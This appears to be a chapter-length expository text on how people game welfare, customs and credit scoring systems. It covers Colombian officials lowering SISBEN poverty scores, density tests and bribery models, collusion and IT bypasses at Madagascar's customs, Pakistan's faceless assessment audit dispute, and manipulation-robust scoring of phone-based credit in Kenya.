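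A government could avoid most of these questions by paying everyone in the poorest areas and nobody elsewhere. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that purely geographic targeting would raise the cost of reaching its poverty goal by 45 percent. That extra cost would be justified only if gaming wasted at least about 31 percent of a household-level programme's budget, since losing that share also raises the cost of a given result by 45 percent. Brazil's 22.5 percent is below this level even if every ineligible family was gaming. Geographic targeting would also give people a reason to fake their addresses, and in the Brazilian sample 14.8 percent of addresses were already wrong or impossible to find.

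## How local officials alter eligibility scores

The staff who keep the records can change the answers of a whole town, while applicants can change only their own. Under Colombia's first national poverty score, mayors could do this and had a reason to at election time.

### A score calculated in the town hall

Colombia began scoring households in the mid-1990s with SISBEN, a system for selecting welfare beneficiaries. A formula with fixed weights added up points for education, housing, utilities and a demographic component that included income. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100. In cities, a family with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidized health insurance. After 2002, programmes for housing, schooling and food for the elderly used the score too.

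The national planning department wrote the questionnaire and the software. Municipalities decided when to hold interviews, sent out the enumerators and processed the answers themselves. Each kept its own isolated database, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy paper from CONPES, the government's economic council.

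An official who knew the weights had to change very little. Take a family of four, with two children and two workers, in two rooms with brick walls, a cement floor, a tiled roof without a ceiling and a few basic appliances. They have piped water, a toilet connected to the sewer and rubbish collection. The main earner finished primary school and is self-employed without social security, family members over 11 average five years of schooling, and income per person is 40 percent of the minimum wage. With the weights that Camacho and Conover reproduce, the points for education, housing, demographics and utilities are

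6.44 + 17.35 + 7.00 + 17.36 = 48.15

and the family doesn't qualify. If someone enters 30 percent of the minimum wage instead of 40, the score falls to 46.80 and the family does. Entering a latrine instead of the toilet would take off 4.38 points.

### From extra interviews to lower scores

Camacho and Conover analysed about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before the one in 1997. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could please voters by sending enumerators, which was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt.

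Some time after July 1997, the planning department explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the peaks around elections disappeared, and many more people scored just below the eligibility threshold than just above it.

Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model of a mayor who can win votes by holding interviews before an election or by lowering scores. The share of ineligible people whose scores it pays the mayor to lower is

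p = ψφRb[1 − F(47)] / c

Here R is the value of winning the election, b is the benefit's value to a voter, 1 − F(47) is the share of people above the threshold, and c is the cost of cheating. The term φ is larger when party loyalties vary less, so that a favour sways more voters, and ψ is larger when the election is more competitive. The pamphlet lowered c. Voters were also learning that an interview didn't guarantee a benefit, which made extra interviews less useful to a mayor. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later.

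### How a density test detects the break

Suppose 30,000 people have each whole-number score from 44 to 51, and officials take four points off a third of the people at each score from 48 to 51. Then 40,000 people have each score from 44 to 47, and 20,000 have each score from 48 to 51.

A density test measures this drop. Analysts fit one line to the distribution below the threshold and another to the distribution above it, extend both to the threshold, and take the difference in height:

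θ = f(47, from below) − f(47, from above)

Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero, because the score adds up many separate traits and families' circumstances don't change abruptly at 47. Analysts compare θ with its standard error to judge whether chance could have produced it. In the Colombian data, where f is the percentage of people at each score, θ was at most 0.08 in every year from 1994 to 1997, but it was 0.87 in 1998 and reached 1.68 in 2001.

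The test can't identify who moved the scores. In Georgia, a cluster below the threshold could form without anyone lying, because families who had narrowly missed it asked for second interviews. That explanation fits Colombia poorly, because municipalities there generally interviewed each household once. The test also misses large changes. If an official lowers a score from 60 to 31, the number of households just above and just below 47 stays the same.

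Altering scores near an eligibility threshold also undermines a common method of evaluating programmes. Researchers compare people just below the threshold with people just above it, assuming that only chance separates them. If a mayor decided who ended up below, the two groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison can misstate the benefit's effect.

### Which step officials manipulated

Camacho and Conover recalculated every score from the recorded answers to find out whether officials had overwritten the final totals. The housing and utilities points matched for more than 99 percent of households, and the education points for 97.5 percent. The demographic points differed for 11 percent, mostly because staff had to type in that year's minimum wage and some entered another figure, by accident or on purpose. The distribution of recalculated scores dropped just as sharply at 47. So in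 most municipalities the totals were calculated correctly from the answers, and any false information was in the answers.

A few places used cruder methods. Four municipalities in one state recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all below the threshold. About eight others gave thousands of families a score of zero, which requires the lowest-scoring answer to every question.

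Camacho and Conover then searched for families with the same points in all four components as another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people where such matches were most common. Of these people, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national survey. Some 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave all of them 31 points. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

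The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because very poor neighbours are more likely than others to give the same honest answers. The flagged people also make up only about 2 percent of the urban records. But neither an honest process nor enumerators selling answers door to door would produce 45,000 matching interviews in a day.

Camacho and Conover conclude that much of the manipulation took place during or after data entry, when someone in the municipality changed the stored answers. The evidence is very strong that false answers, rather than false totals, caused most of the break. The evidence on who supplied those answers is weaker, because a family's lie and a clerk's false entry leave the same record. The timing suggests that officials were involved, since they had just received the formula, although they could have passed it on to enumerators or residents.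 Field staff in Dakar made many wrong entries out of ignorance, but ignorance would not produce errors that cluster on one side of an eligibility threshold.

### Innocent explanations for the break

Camacho and Conover tested whether the formula itself yields more scores just under 47 than just over it. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47. This count treats every combination as equally likely, so household surveys are a better check. They applied the formula to surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had no benefit to gain, and found no jump in any of them. The 1993 survey was a pilot for SISBEN with almost identical questions, but the wording of the later two may have differed more.

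The surveys also make it unlikely that the 1999 recession, in which the economy shrank by 4.2 percent, caused the break. If lasting poverty had caused it, the break should have appeared in the 2003 survey as well.

The pattern in the scores does not appear to come from municipalities getting better at finding poor families. Apart from the election peaks, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, and the municipalities that held interviews did not become significantly poorer or richer over time. Camacho and Conover also compared neighbourhoods block by block in four large municipalities, and the one whose results they show had no sign that interviewers had moved on to poorer streets. Better targeting would also have lowered scores generally, without a sudden drop at 47.

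By a rough calculation, officials and others changed the scores of about three million people between 1994 and 2003, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified according to the surveys. This cost about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed the help. A family with 48 points is hardly richer than one with 47, and Camacho and Conover accept that lowering the scores of people in real need would have done some good. They can't tell how many were in need, because the only detailed information on these families is in the altered files.

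### Close elections, newspapers and community groups

If mayors lowered scores to win votes, the break should be larger where elections are close. Camacho and Conover measured competitiveness as one minus the gap between the winner's and runner-up's vote shares. They compared each municipality with itself across elections, using interviews from the six months before each vote. The break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger when the previous election had been one standard deviation more competitive.

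This is suggestive, but it is based on 132 observations. For the same six months a year earlier, when mayors had less reason to cheat, the estimate was 0.07. The standard errors are 0.08 and 0.05, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Estimates for the months from November to April before an election were close to zero, which fits the theory better.

The evidence on local scrutiny is weaker still. Breaks were slightly smaller where there were more community organizations or where the main national newspaper sold more copies. In the appendix to the published article, being one standard deviation higher on either measure was associated with a break only 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations smaller. These results compare municipalities, which can differ in many other ways, and the newspaper figures are from 2004, after the manipulation. The 2010 working paper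 included them among its main findings, but the 2011 abstract mentions only close elections.

### Bribes and the number of criteria

Analysts usually add criteria to a proxy means test because each one makes the prediction a little more accurate. But when officials take bribes, more criteria can make targeting worse, because breaches of a complicated rule are harder to prove. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) makes this argument using a model of an official who may be corrupt.

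A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. An official who sells a welfare card to an ineligible family gains a bribe b and risks a penalty F if an inspector can prove the breach, which happens with probability π. The sale is worthwhile if

b > πF

Suppose an official is offered a 500-rupee bribe to certify an ineligible household, and the penalty is 10,000 rupees. If the only rule is that cardholders may not own a motorbike, an inspector who sees one outside the house has proof. If the probability of being penalized (π) is 10 percent, the expected penalty is 1,000 rupees and the official refuses the bribe. If eligibility instead depends on a score from thirty traits, the inspector has to measure all thirty again, and the official can blame an honest mistake or a change since the interview. If π is then 2 percent, the expected penalty is 200 rupees and the official takes the bribe.

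The motorbike rule might give cards to 100 families who aren't poor. The thirty-trait score might give cards to only 60 such families if officials are honest, but to 140 if officials sell another 80 cards. An analyst who tests both rules on survey data would see the 100 and the 60 but not the 80 cards sold.

Niehaus and colleagues examined the allocation of India's Below Poverty Line cards, which give access to several welfare schemes. Less eligible households were less likely to have a card and paid larger bribes for one, consistent with the model. But both effects were weak and rule violations were widespread, so the allocation favoured the poor much less than the official criteria would have. There was little sign that officials broke the rules out of sympathy for people who were poor by some unofficial measure. *Targeting with Agents* calls this soft targeting and describes it as "weak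 at best". This gives reason to doubt that informal favours in Colombia mostly reached people in need, though the two systems differed a great deal.

These findings suggest that the conditions under which extra criteria could do harm exist. They don't show that adding criteria worsened targeting in India, which would require comparing places with longer and shorter lists of criteria. Some researchers already design formulas with this problem in mind. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* uses only traits that officials can plausibly verify, partly to make programme staff easier to hold to account. It leaves out total income and food insecurity.

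Officials can also take bribes from eligible families for classifying them correctly, which leaves no false entry for a density test to find. Basis Point Insight's *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* reports that in an earlier survey in the Indian state of Karnataka, 75 percent of respondents said they had paid a bribe for a Below Poverty Line card. Lawson and Spears (2026), in *Redistribution, Rent-Seeking, and the Welfare Effect of a Universal Basic Income*, count such payments as a cost of targeting, since officials can demand them only because somebody has to decide who is poor.

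More recently, Deccan Herald reported that India's national government had identified 776,000 "suspicious" beneficiaries in Karnataka, including income-tax payers and company directors. A state minister said successive governments had included many people without checking them. Bribes, outdated records or mistaken matches between databases may explain some of these cases. The state planned to restore the cards of anyone it found eligible.

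### SISBEN after the first version

In 2005, Colombia's government introduced a second version of SISBEN with a new questionnaire and formula. It kept the formula secret and, in some municipalities, restricted interviews and benefit awards before elections. The planning department also combined the municipal records into one national database.

The central database soon revealed that citizens were gaming the second formula, which used a neighbourhood's stratum, an official grade that runs from poor to rich. People asked to have a lower stratum recorded in their survey, and according to CONPES, no controls prevented this. Secrecy gave little protection, because anyone could guess that a poorer neighbourhood would lower the score. Camacho and Conover also cite work by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documents individuals manipulating this version.

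The third version, in use from 2011, dropped the stratum. Municipal employees still interviewed families at home, but the planning department calculated and certified the scores, so the employees could no longer enter a total themselves. Although poverty was falling, the number of people with scores under 30, low enough to qualify for almost every national programme, grew by an average of 13 percent a year through the end of 2015. Over the same period, the whole database grew by 4.4 percent a year, and the group with scores from 30 to 50 shrank by 1.7 percent.

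CONPES reports signs of manipulation by users. False answers would produce these signs, but so would honest families who asked for a new survey only after their circumstances had worsened. The formula was also flawed, because its weights came from a 2005 census and eight of its 27 variables determined half the score. Errors of inclusion also rose when the planning department applied the formula to an independent household survey, which tampering with the SISBEN files can't explain. The 2016 paper doesn't accuse local officials, but the data would look the same whether a family lied or an employee recorded a false answer as a favour.

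For the fourth version, which took effect in March 2021, the planning department used machine learning to predict income from many more variables. This version sorts families into four groups, from extreme poverty to not poor. In the presentation *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales*, the department's deputy director lists as an advantage that a few variables no longer dominate the result (Pabón, 2022). This makes a single false answer less valuable. Niehaus and colleagues' reasoning suggests that it could also make a breach harder to prove, unless inspectors can check the individual answers.

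The department made some of those checks easier. Enumerators now scan identity documents and record each home's location on a mobile device, and municipalities send changes daily instead of their whole database once a month. The department also compares answers with administrative records. These changes would make it harder for a clerk to invent 45,000 interviews, but an enumerator can still understate a family's informal earnings.

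Colombia is preparing to replace SISBEN with a Universal Income Registry, which relies mainly on record matching. The transition began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026, and the registry will combine information from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). A mayor can't easily edit records held by so many bodies, but those records may barely cover street traders and day labourers. Brazil's auditors also found far fewer discrepancies by matching records than by visiting homes.

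*Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026) reported that in September the planning department was preparing a decree to extend the transition into 2027 and keep SISBEN as the official system while it corrected distortions in how the registry classified households. Such distortions could come from incomplete or mismatched records and are not in themselves evidence of renewed manipulation. In mid-October, *RUI* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) still gave 31 October as the end of the transition and said that nobody would automatically lose a subsidy before then. Households could look up their group online and file a complaint if they thought it was wrong.

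## Manipulated inspection in customs

Officials in Colombia lowered poverty scores by changing the answers used to calculate them, but customs staff can get around a risk score without changing it. The score only helps decide how closely an inspector should check a shipment, and a bribe can determine which inspector checks it. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this at Madagascar's main port.

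### From declaration to release

An importer usually works through a customs broker, who files an electronic declaration listing the goods and their weight, value and origin. A risk model scores the declaration and helps determine its channel. Goods in the green channel (blue in Madagascar) leave without inspection. In the yellow channel an inspector checks the documents, and in the red channel the inspector should also examine the cargo. Software picks the inspector, who decides how much tax is due.

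More than 100 customs agencies use the same clearance software as Madagascar, according to the 2021 working paper by Chalendard and colleagues. By default, the software assigns declarations to inspectors at random, allowing for workload. This rule is fixed and does not learn or optimize, but people can interfere at every step around it.

| Step | What should happen | How someone can interfere |
|---|---|---|
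| Registration | The broker describes the goods truthfully | The broker understates their value or describes them vaguely |
| Channel | The inspector follows the risk model's advice or has a good reason not to | The inspector moves the goods to an easier channel |
| Assignment | Software picks an inspector by workload | IT staff or the port manager pick a friendly one |
| Assessment | The inspector corrects false values | The inspector accepts them |
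| Payment | The importer pays and collects the goods | The importer cancels the declaration and files it again |

A false value at registration may lower the risk score, but the other four kinds of interference work even when the score is right.

### Inspectors and brokers who met too often

Customs brings in 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue, most of it through the port of Toamasina, which employs about 16 inspectors. An inspector there earns about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's GDP per person, plus a share of the fines she issues, which gives her a financial reason to find fraud. But her pay is small compared with what she could make from corruption, and only 6 percent of inspectors in a 2017 survey said customs punished unethical conduct.

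Under the official rule, an inspector who handles 6 percent of all declarations should also handle about 6 percent of each broker's. Chalendard and colleagues measured how far each pair departed from this:

excess share = inspector's share of the broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

Suppose a broker files 200 declarations in six months. Under random assignment, this inspector should receive about 12 of them (6%), and rarely more than 20. If she handles 40 (20%), her excess share is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and flagged only the inspector-broker pairs that were matched more often than chance could plausibly explain.

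From January 2015 to mid-November 2017, flagged pairs accounted for 10.3 percent of declarations. Their share was zero among untaxed imports and 1 percent among shipments from trusted firms that skip inspection, two groups in which nobody would gain much by choosing the inspector.

The risk model still rated the brokers' declarations as riskier. When a pair's excess share was 10 points higher, its declarations scored about half a point higher on the nine-point risk scale, and the declared prices were about 6 percent lower relative to the median for similar imports. Yet inspectors treated these declarations more leniently than others with similar risks. For the same 10-point difference, they cleared declarations 20 percent (about four hours) faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average chance of 8 percent.

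A more accurate score helps little if the inspector who receives the declaration has agreed to ignore it. In a randomized trial in Madagascar's customs, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption appeared to weaken the effect. Anne, Chalendard and colleagues (2023) conclude that tariff enforcement in the country recovers little of the lost revenue. Corrupt inspectors also record fraudulent declarations as clean, so a model trained on recorded fraud could learn to rate the brokers who pay bribes as low-risk. This would be worse than learning only from the firms that inspectors chose to audit.

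Nobody observed a bribe being paid. An inspector might innocently work faster with a broker she knows, or check less carefully when she is busy, but the results hardly changed when Chalendard and colleagues accounted for past dealings and workload. When they showed the port manager their analysis, he acknowledged that manipulation was prevalent. An outside auditor had also noticed long queues at the office of the head of IT, who would not normally receive clients.

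The average declaration from a flagged pair brought in 11,423 dollars in tax, and the researchers estimate that it would have brought in 2,962 dollars more, or 26 percent, without the scheme. Since flagged pairs handled about a tenth of declarations, the lost tax comes to about 3 percent of all taxes collected at the port. The estimate depends on the true value of the goods, which the researchers inferred from prices reported by exporting countries. It also leaves out other forms of corruption, such as bribes to inspectors whom the software picked at random.

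Two inspectors typically accounted for 55 percent of the losses in any half-year. The most corrupt inspectors still collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they received the most valuable shipments. For example, an inspector who collects 15,000 of the 20,000 dollars due on a valuable shipment seems to outperform an honest one who collects the full 10,000 due on an ordinary shipment. Customs paid quarterly bonuses for clearance speed, fraud detection and revenue. The inspectors themselves gamed this specification, since their scheme could improve their figures on speed and revenue.

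### How staff bypassed random assignment

After seeing the early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 he also put GasyNet, the company that already supplied the risk scores, in charge of assigning inspectors. GasyNet chose them at random with its own software, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

The manipulation resumed about four months later. Customs IT staff had found that they could briefly switch off the automatic notice GasyNet received of each new declaration. GasyNet's draw was still random, but it no longer included every declaration. Of the 17,736 declarations registered in the year after the change, 1,275, or about 7 percent, bypassed the draw. Many probably belonged to brokers who had no part in the scheme and happened to file while the notice was off. But the withheld declarations went disproportionately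 to inspectors who had handled the same brokers' declarations too often before the reform.

GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing its daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Testing whether the draw was random would not have revealed them, because the draw was fair for every declaration GasyNet received. Better IT infrastructure eventually ended this form of manipulation.

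The bypass also let the researchers check their method. A few inspectors and brokers still met unusually often by chance on declarations that GasyNet did assign, but those inspectors cleared the goods no faster and were no less likely to record fraud. Preferential treatment appeared only among the withheld declarations, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the earlier pattern.

Tax revenue rose in the first months of the reform, but the gains did not last. By a rough estimate, the new manipulation cost 2.6 percent of the taxes collected during this period, nearly as much as the old scheme, though it involved fewer declarations. Withheld declarations that reached a favoured inspector would have yielded more than twice as much tax without the manipulation.

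### Pakistan's faceless assessment

Pakistan tried to prevent such pairings by keeping traders apart from the officers who assess their goods. The Federal Board of Revenue (FBR), the national tax authority, announced that it had launched Faceless Customs Assessment in Karachi in December 2024 and begun sending import declarations to a separate Central Appraising Unit. The system sets rules for who checks the goods and does not predict anything. It also limits what officers can see of each declaration, which auditors later said made the assessments worse, according to Dawn.

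People were trying to get around the system within weeks. On 1 February 2025 FBR announced that it had foiled "an attempt to game" it. FBR had suspended the licences of 45 customs agents and suspended an appraising officer accused of helping them. Three people were under arrest. FBR did not explain how the scheme worked.

Auditors also found that importers were cancelling declarations and filing them again. When customs found a false description or value, the importer asked to cancel the declaration instead of paying, and officials agreed. Days or weeks later, the importer filed the same false declaration again, and customs assessed it at a lower tax. Faceless assessment can help such an importer if each filing goes to a different officer. If one officer in five would miss the false entry, an importer who can file three times has a 49 percent chance of getting it through (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).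 Showing each officer what the previous one found would remove most of this advantage.

### Rs 38 billion or Rs 100 billion

These findings come from a report by FBR's own auditors on the period from 16 December 2024 to 15 March 2025. They examined 13,140 declarations and found discrepancies in 2,530, or 19 percent. Of the declarations they examined, 76 percent had gone through the red channel, but nearly 60 percent of all imports go through the green channel, so 19 percent is not the error rate for all imports.

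Custom News reported that the audit put the revenue loss at Rs 37.8 billion. Only Rs 5.0 billion of this was evaded duty and tax, and another Rs 2.4 billion was lost fines. The remaining Rs 30.4 billion, or 80 percent, was fines that officers might have imposed if they had opened formal cases against importers. These potential fines cover only declarations with evasion of at least a million rupees. Custom News mentions 6,669 such cases among 21,925 declarations with evasion. Since 21,925 is more than the whole sample, the potential fines seem to come from a wider set of records.

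Dawn reported a loss of about Rs 100 billion but did not show how it calculated that figure. Adding up the amounts in its article gives about Rs 102 billion, but that sum is wrong in two ways. It includes the full value of restricted goods that customs cleared, Rs 10.5 billion, which is not all lost revenue. It also adds the Rs 30.4 billion in potential fines to a broader estimate of Rs 53.5 billion that appears to include the same cases.

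At a briefing in September 2025, FBR called the leaked findings "preliminary, exaggerated, and in some cases factually incorrect". It said revenue had risen by nearly 30 percent since the launch and that cases against traders who broke the rules had increased fourfold. Dawn reported that officials also presented figures showing that revenue per declaration had risen over seven months at Karachi's port and dry ports. One official alleged that some of the auditors had grievances about promotions.

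FBR's answer is strongest on luxury cars. Press reports of the audit said that customs had cleared a Toyota Land Cruiser at a value of Rs 17,635. FBR replied in an August 2025 press release, *Beneficiaries of Old System Malign Faceless Customs System*, that officers had assessed the car at Rs 10.05 million and collected Rs 47.2 million in duty and taxes. The audit's totals support this reply. Importers stated a combined value of Rs 670 million in 1,335 declarations of luxury vehicles, and officers raised it to Rs 7.25 billion. These importers may still have deserved fines, but officers did not base the tax on the false values.

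Neither the audit nor FBR's figures settle the wider dispute over faceless assessment. The auditors' reassessments, if correct, show that officers undertaxed particular shipments, but not that faceless assessment caused the errors. The audit covered only the months after the launch, and officers may have made as many mistakes before. FBR compares revenue before and after the launch, but revenue also depends on how much people import, on tariffs and on the exchange rate. Revenue per declaration adjusts for the number of declarations, but it still rises if people import more cars and fewer cheap goods. A fourfold rise in cases could mean stricter officers or more cheating.

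Both sides could be right, since revenue can rise 30 percent even with Rs 5 billion of evasion. A better test would be to reassess random samples of declarations from before and after the launch by the same method. For now, all the main figures come from inside FBR, which also set up the inquiry into who leaked the audit.

### The move to Islamabad

FBR has continued to expand the system. It moved the appraising unit from Karachi to Islamabad, and in late October 2026 it said it would not reverse the move. According to FBR figures reported in *fbr faceless customs assessment* (Ansari, 2026), average clearance time had fallen from 40.2 to 20.57 hours. FBR dismissed contrary figures from the textile mills' association as mostly from the first months of implementation, and asked traders for specific cases that it could verify. Faster clearance helps honest importers, but in Madagascar it was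 the suspicious declarations that cleared unusually fast. If FBR's average includes the green channel, it would also fall whenever more goods skipped inspection.

Some traders accept faceless assessment but object to the way Pakistan introduced it. FBR abolished the specialist groups that assessed goods from particular industries. In July 2026 the customs advisory council of the country's main trade federation called for an independent review of this change (Mufti, 2026, *کسٹمزکے گروپ لیس اسیسمنٹ ماڈل کے آزادانہ جائزے کا مطالبہ*). The council pointed out that India kept its specialist groups when it introduced faceless assessment. The concern is reasonable, since matching difficult cases with experienced staff also mattered at Peru's environmental agency.

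In 2025 FBR planned to staff the Islamabad centre mainly with new graduates on three-year contracts. In Toamasina, new inspectors handled a much smaller share of suspicious declarations than established ones, so hiring new graduates may make collusion less likely. But new graduates know less about what goods are worth, and without specialist groups they have fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

The method has also spread beyond customs. In September 2026 FBR set up a National Faceless Centre to end direct contact between taxpayers and tax officers, according to Daily Pakistan's *National Faceless Centre* (2026). But imported cargo still has to pass through a port, and officers in Karachi still examine it there. A bribed examiner can send a false report to an honest assessor in Islamabad who has never met the importer.

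## Phone-based credit scores and the cost of changing behaviour

An importer in Toamasina needed a friendly inspector to get around the customs risk score. People who borrow by phone can raise their scores on their own, because lenders score everyday habits such as calling, texting and moving money. Some of these habits take almost no effort to change, while others are hard to fake. In a field experiment in Nairobi, researchers measured how hard different habits are to change and used the results to build a score that stays more accurate when people know how it works.

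### How lenders turn phone use into a credit record

Digital lenders use an algorithm to approve or refuse loans, often within seconds and without meeting the customer. Carboni's *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* lists the data they use instead of collateral: phone records, airtime purchases and mobile money transactions, which are payments from an account with a phone company. Lenders often want at least six months of history. Safaricom, which runs Kenya's M-Pesa mobile money service, uses customers' transactions to set limits on its Fuliza overdraft, which had 9.1 million active users in 2025. A third of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile money provider in 2024. The Kenyan government also lends by phone, through its Hustler Fund.

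A lender fits a regression or a more flexible machine-learning model to predict repayment from past borrowers' phone records, then uses it to score new applicants. Like a proxy means test, the model only makes predictions, so any gaming comes from the borrowers.

Phone use helps predict repayment. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen matched call records to the repayment of credit from a South American phone company. The fifth of customers with the riskiest patterns of phone use were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. Among customers with thin financial histories, the researchers found that the method predicted repayment better than models using credit bureau information. But a test on past records can't show how well the method works once borrowers know that their phone use affects their credit. Lending based on phone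 use also remains risky. According to Carboni, providers commonly plan for 30 to 40 percent of borrowers to default.

Lenders, like tax offices, have selective labels, because they see repayment only on the loans they approve. They can fix this by approving some applications at random, which means lending to some people the score would have turned down. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* uses data from a large Kenyan lender that did this.

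### Borrowers who study the score

Bloomberg reported in 2015 on a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data and work out how a lender approved loans. After several months, he took 30,000 dollars in one day and disappeared. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites this case and a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, in which people named getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. An earlier version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), also reports that several lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their scores.

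This evidence shows that some people respond to the scores, but not how many or how much it costs lenders. *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), a report by the consultancy MicroSave, found that 26.4 percent of Kenyan borrowers had taken two consecutive loans within 30 days. Many of these loans last only a week or two, so an honest customer can repay one and take another in that time. The report is therefore wrong to call the pattern "a definite indicator of identity fraud".

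Saving to get a bigger loan may not be gaming either. If the borrower keeps the money in her account, she is more likely to repay, and the lender gets what it wanted from the score. But if she borrows the money from her sister for a week and then returns it, her score rises but she is no more likely to repay. Björkegren and colleagues study only the second kind of change. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), a still earlier version, they say that their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome itself.

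### A score that allows for gaming

Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The designer first chooses a classifier, a rule that sorts people into categories. People then see the rule and change their features if the better category is worth the cost. The designer should therefore choose the rule that will work best after people have reacted. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the paper proves that even a nearly optimal classifier is in general too hard to compute efficiently, but gives a fast method for certain kinds of cost.

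That work was theoretical, and it assumed that the designer knew the costs and that they were the same for everyone. Björkegren and colleagues wanted to estimate them from data and let them differ between people. They replaced the categories with a score on a sliding scale, which makes the mathematics simpler. Suppose a rule pays

α + βx

for a behaviour x, such as the number of texts a person sends in a week. Left alone, she would send n texts. The manipulation cost is what she pays, in money or effort, to depart from n, and the model assumes that it grows with the square of the change. Her gain is then

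α + βx − ½C(x − n)²

The first few extra texts are almost free, but each one is more trouble than the last. She stops when the next text would cost as much as it earns, which is when C(x − n) = β. Therefore

x = n + β/C

A behaviour shifts in proportion to its weight β in the credit score and in inverse proportion to the cost C of changing it. With several behaviours, C becomes a matrix, because faking one may make another easier to fake. For example, someone who pays friends to call her back will probably also send more texts.

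The robust rule is still a regression that minimizes squared error, but it minimizes the error left after people have changed their behaviour. Ordinary least squares treats their behaviour as fixed.

### An example with two habits

Suppose a lender's ideal credit limit for each customer, in dollars, is

50 + 9x₁ + 4x₂ + chance

where x₁ is texts sent and x₂ is calls received, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The two have a correlation of 0.8, since sociable people do more of both. Texts are the better predictor, but half the customers can fake them at a cost of C = 10. The other half never fake anything, and nobody can fake calls received.

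A regression on honest data gives weights of 9 and 4. Once customers know the rule, those who can fake their texting raise it by 9/10 = 0.9 standard deviations, which raises their limits by 9 × 0.9 = 8.10 dollars.

The lender could keep its weights and take 8.10 dollars off every limit if everyone did this, but only half do, and the lender can't tell them from people who naturally text a lot. With the old weights, the best it can do is take the average, 4.05 dollars, off every limit. Limits are then 4.05 dollars too high for the half who do this and 4.05 dollars too low for everyone else, which adds 16.4 to the mean squared error.

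The lender does better by relying less on texts. If it gives them a weight of β₁ and adjusts the weight on calls to match, the added error is

0.36(9 − β₁)² + (β₁²/20)²

The first term, the information lost by underusing texts, is fairly small because calls received carry much of the same information. The second term, the noise from faking, grows very fast with the weight, since a higher weight encourages more faking and makes each fake text worth more. The sum is smallest at β₁ = 6, and the best weight on calls is then 6.4. Texts go from having more than twice the weight of calls to having slightly less weight than calls. Customers who fake gain 3.60 dollars instead of 8.10, and the added error falls from 16.4 to 6.5.

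If nobody fakes, the robust rule still adds 6.5 to the error, while the original rule adds none. Half of the 6.5 comes from giving texts too little weight, and half from lowering every limit by 1.80 dollars to offset the expected faking.

The lender must also stick to the new weights. Once customers have settled into moderate faking, an ordinary regression on their latest data would give texts a weight of 7.2. This looks like an improvement, but a lender that adopts it will soon see more faking. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* lists government targeting as a case where the designer can commit to flatter weights, and lending as one where a competitive market settles on the weights that are best for the current data. A ministry that publishes a formula in law may therefore find it easier to keep using the robust approach than a lender whose rivals can undercut it.

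### What it costs to send a text in Nairobi

To measure the costs, Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and apps opened. The app could not lend money because of financial regulations, but it paid weekly rewards through mobile money.

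In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. A few offers instead deducted money for each action. Both the behaviour and the amount were random, so comparing behaviour across offers shows how strongly people respond to financial incentives.

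| Behaviour | Estimated cost C, in US cents per action squared | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The last column is 1/C. Sending texts had the lowest estimated cost of any behaviour, and receiving them was almost as easy, presumably because friends reply. Calls had higher costs, especially incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Costs are comparable only between similar units, because adding a second to a person's average call length is a different sort of task from sending one more text.

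The estimates for single behaviours are rough. A simpler regression on the same offers gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent offered, with a standard error of 16. Estimates of how one behaviour affects another were so imprecise that the researchers set these effects to zero. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as a quadratic cost implies, although people seemed to react less to deductions.

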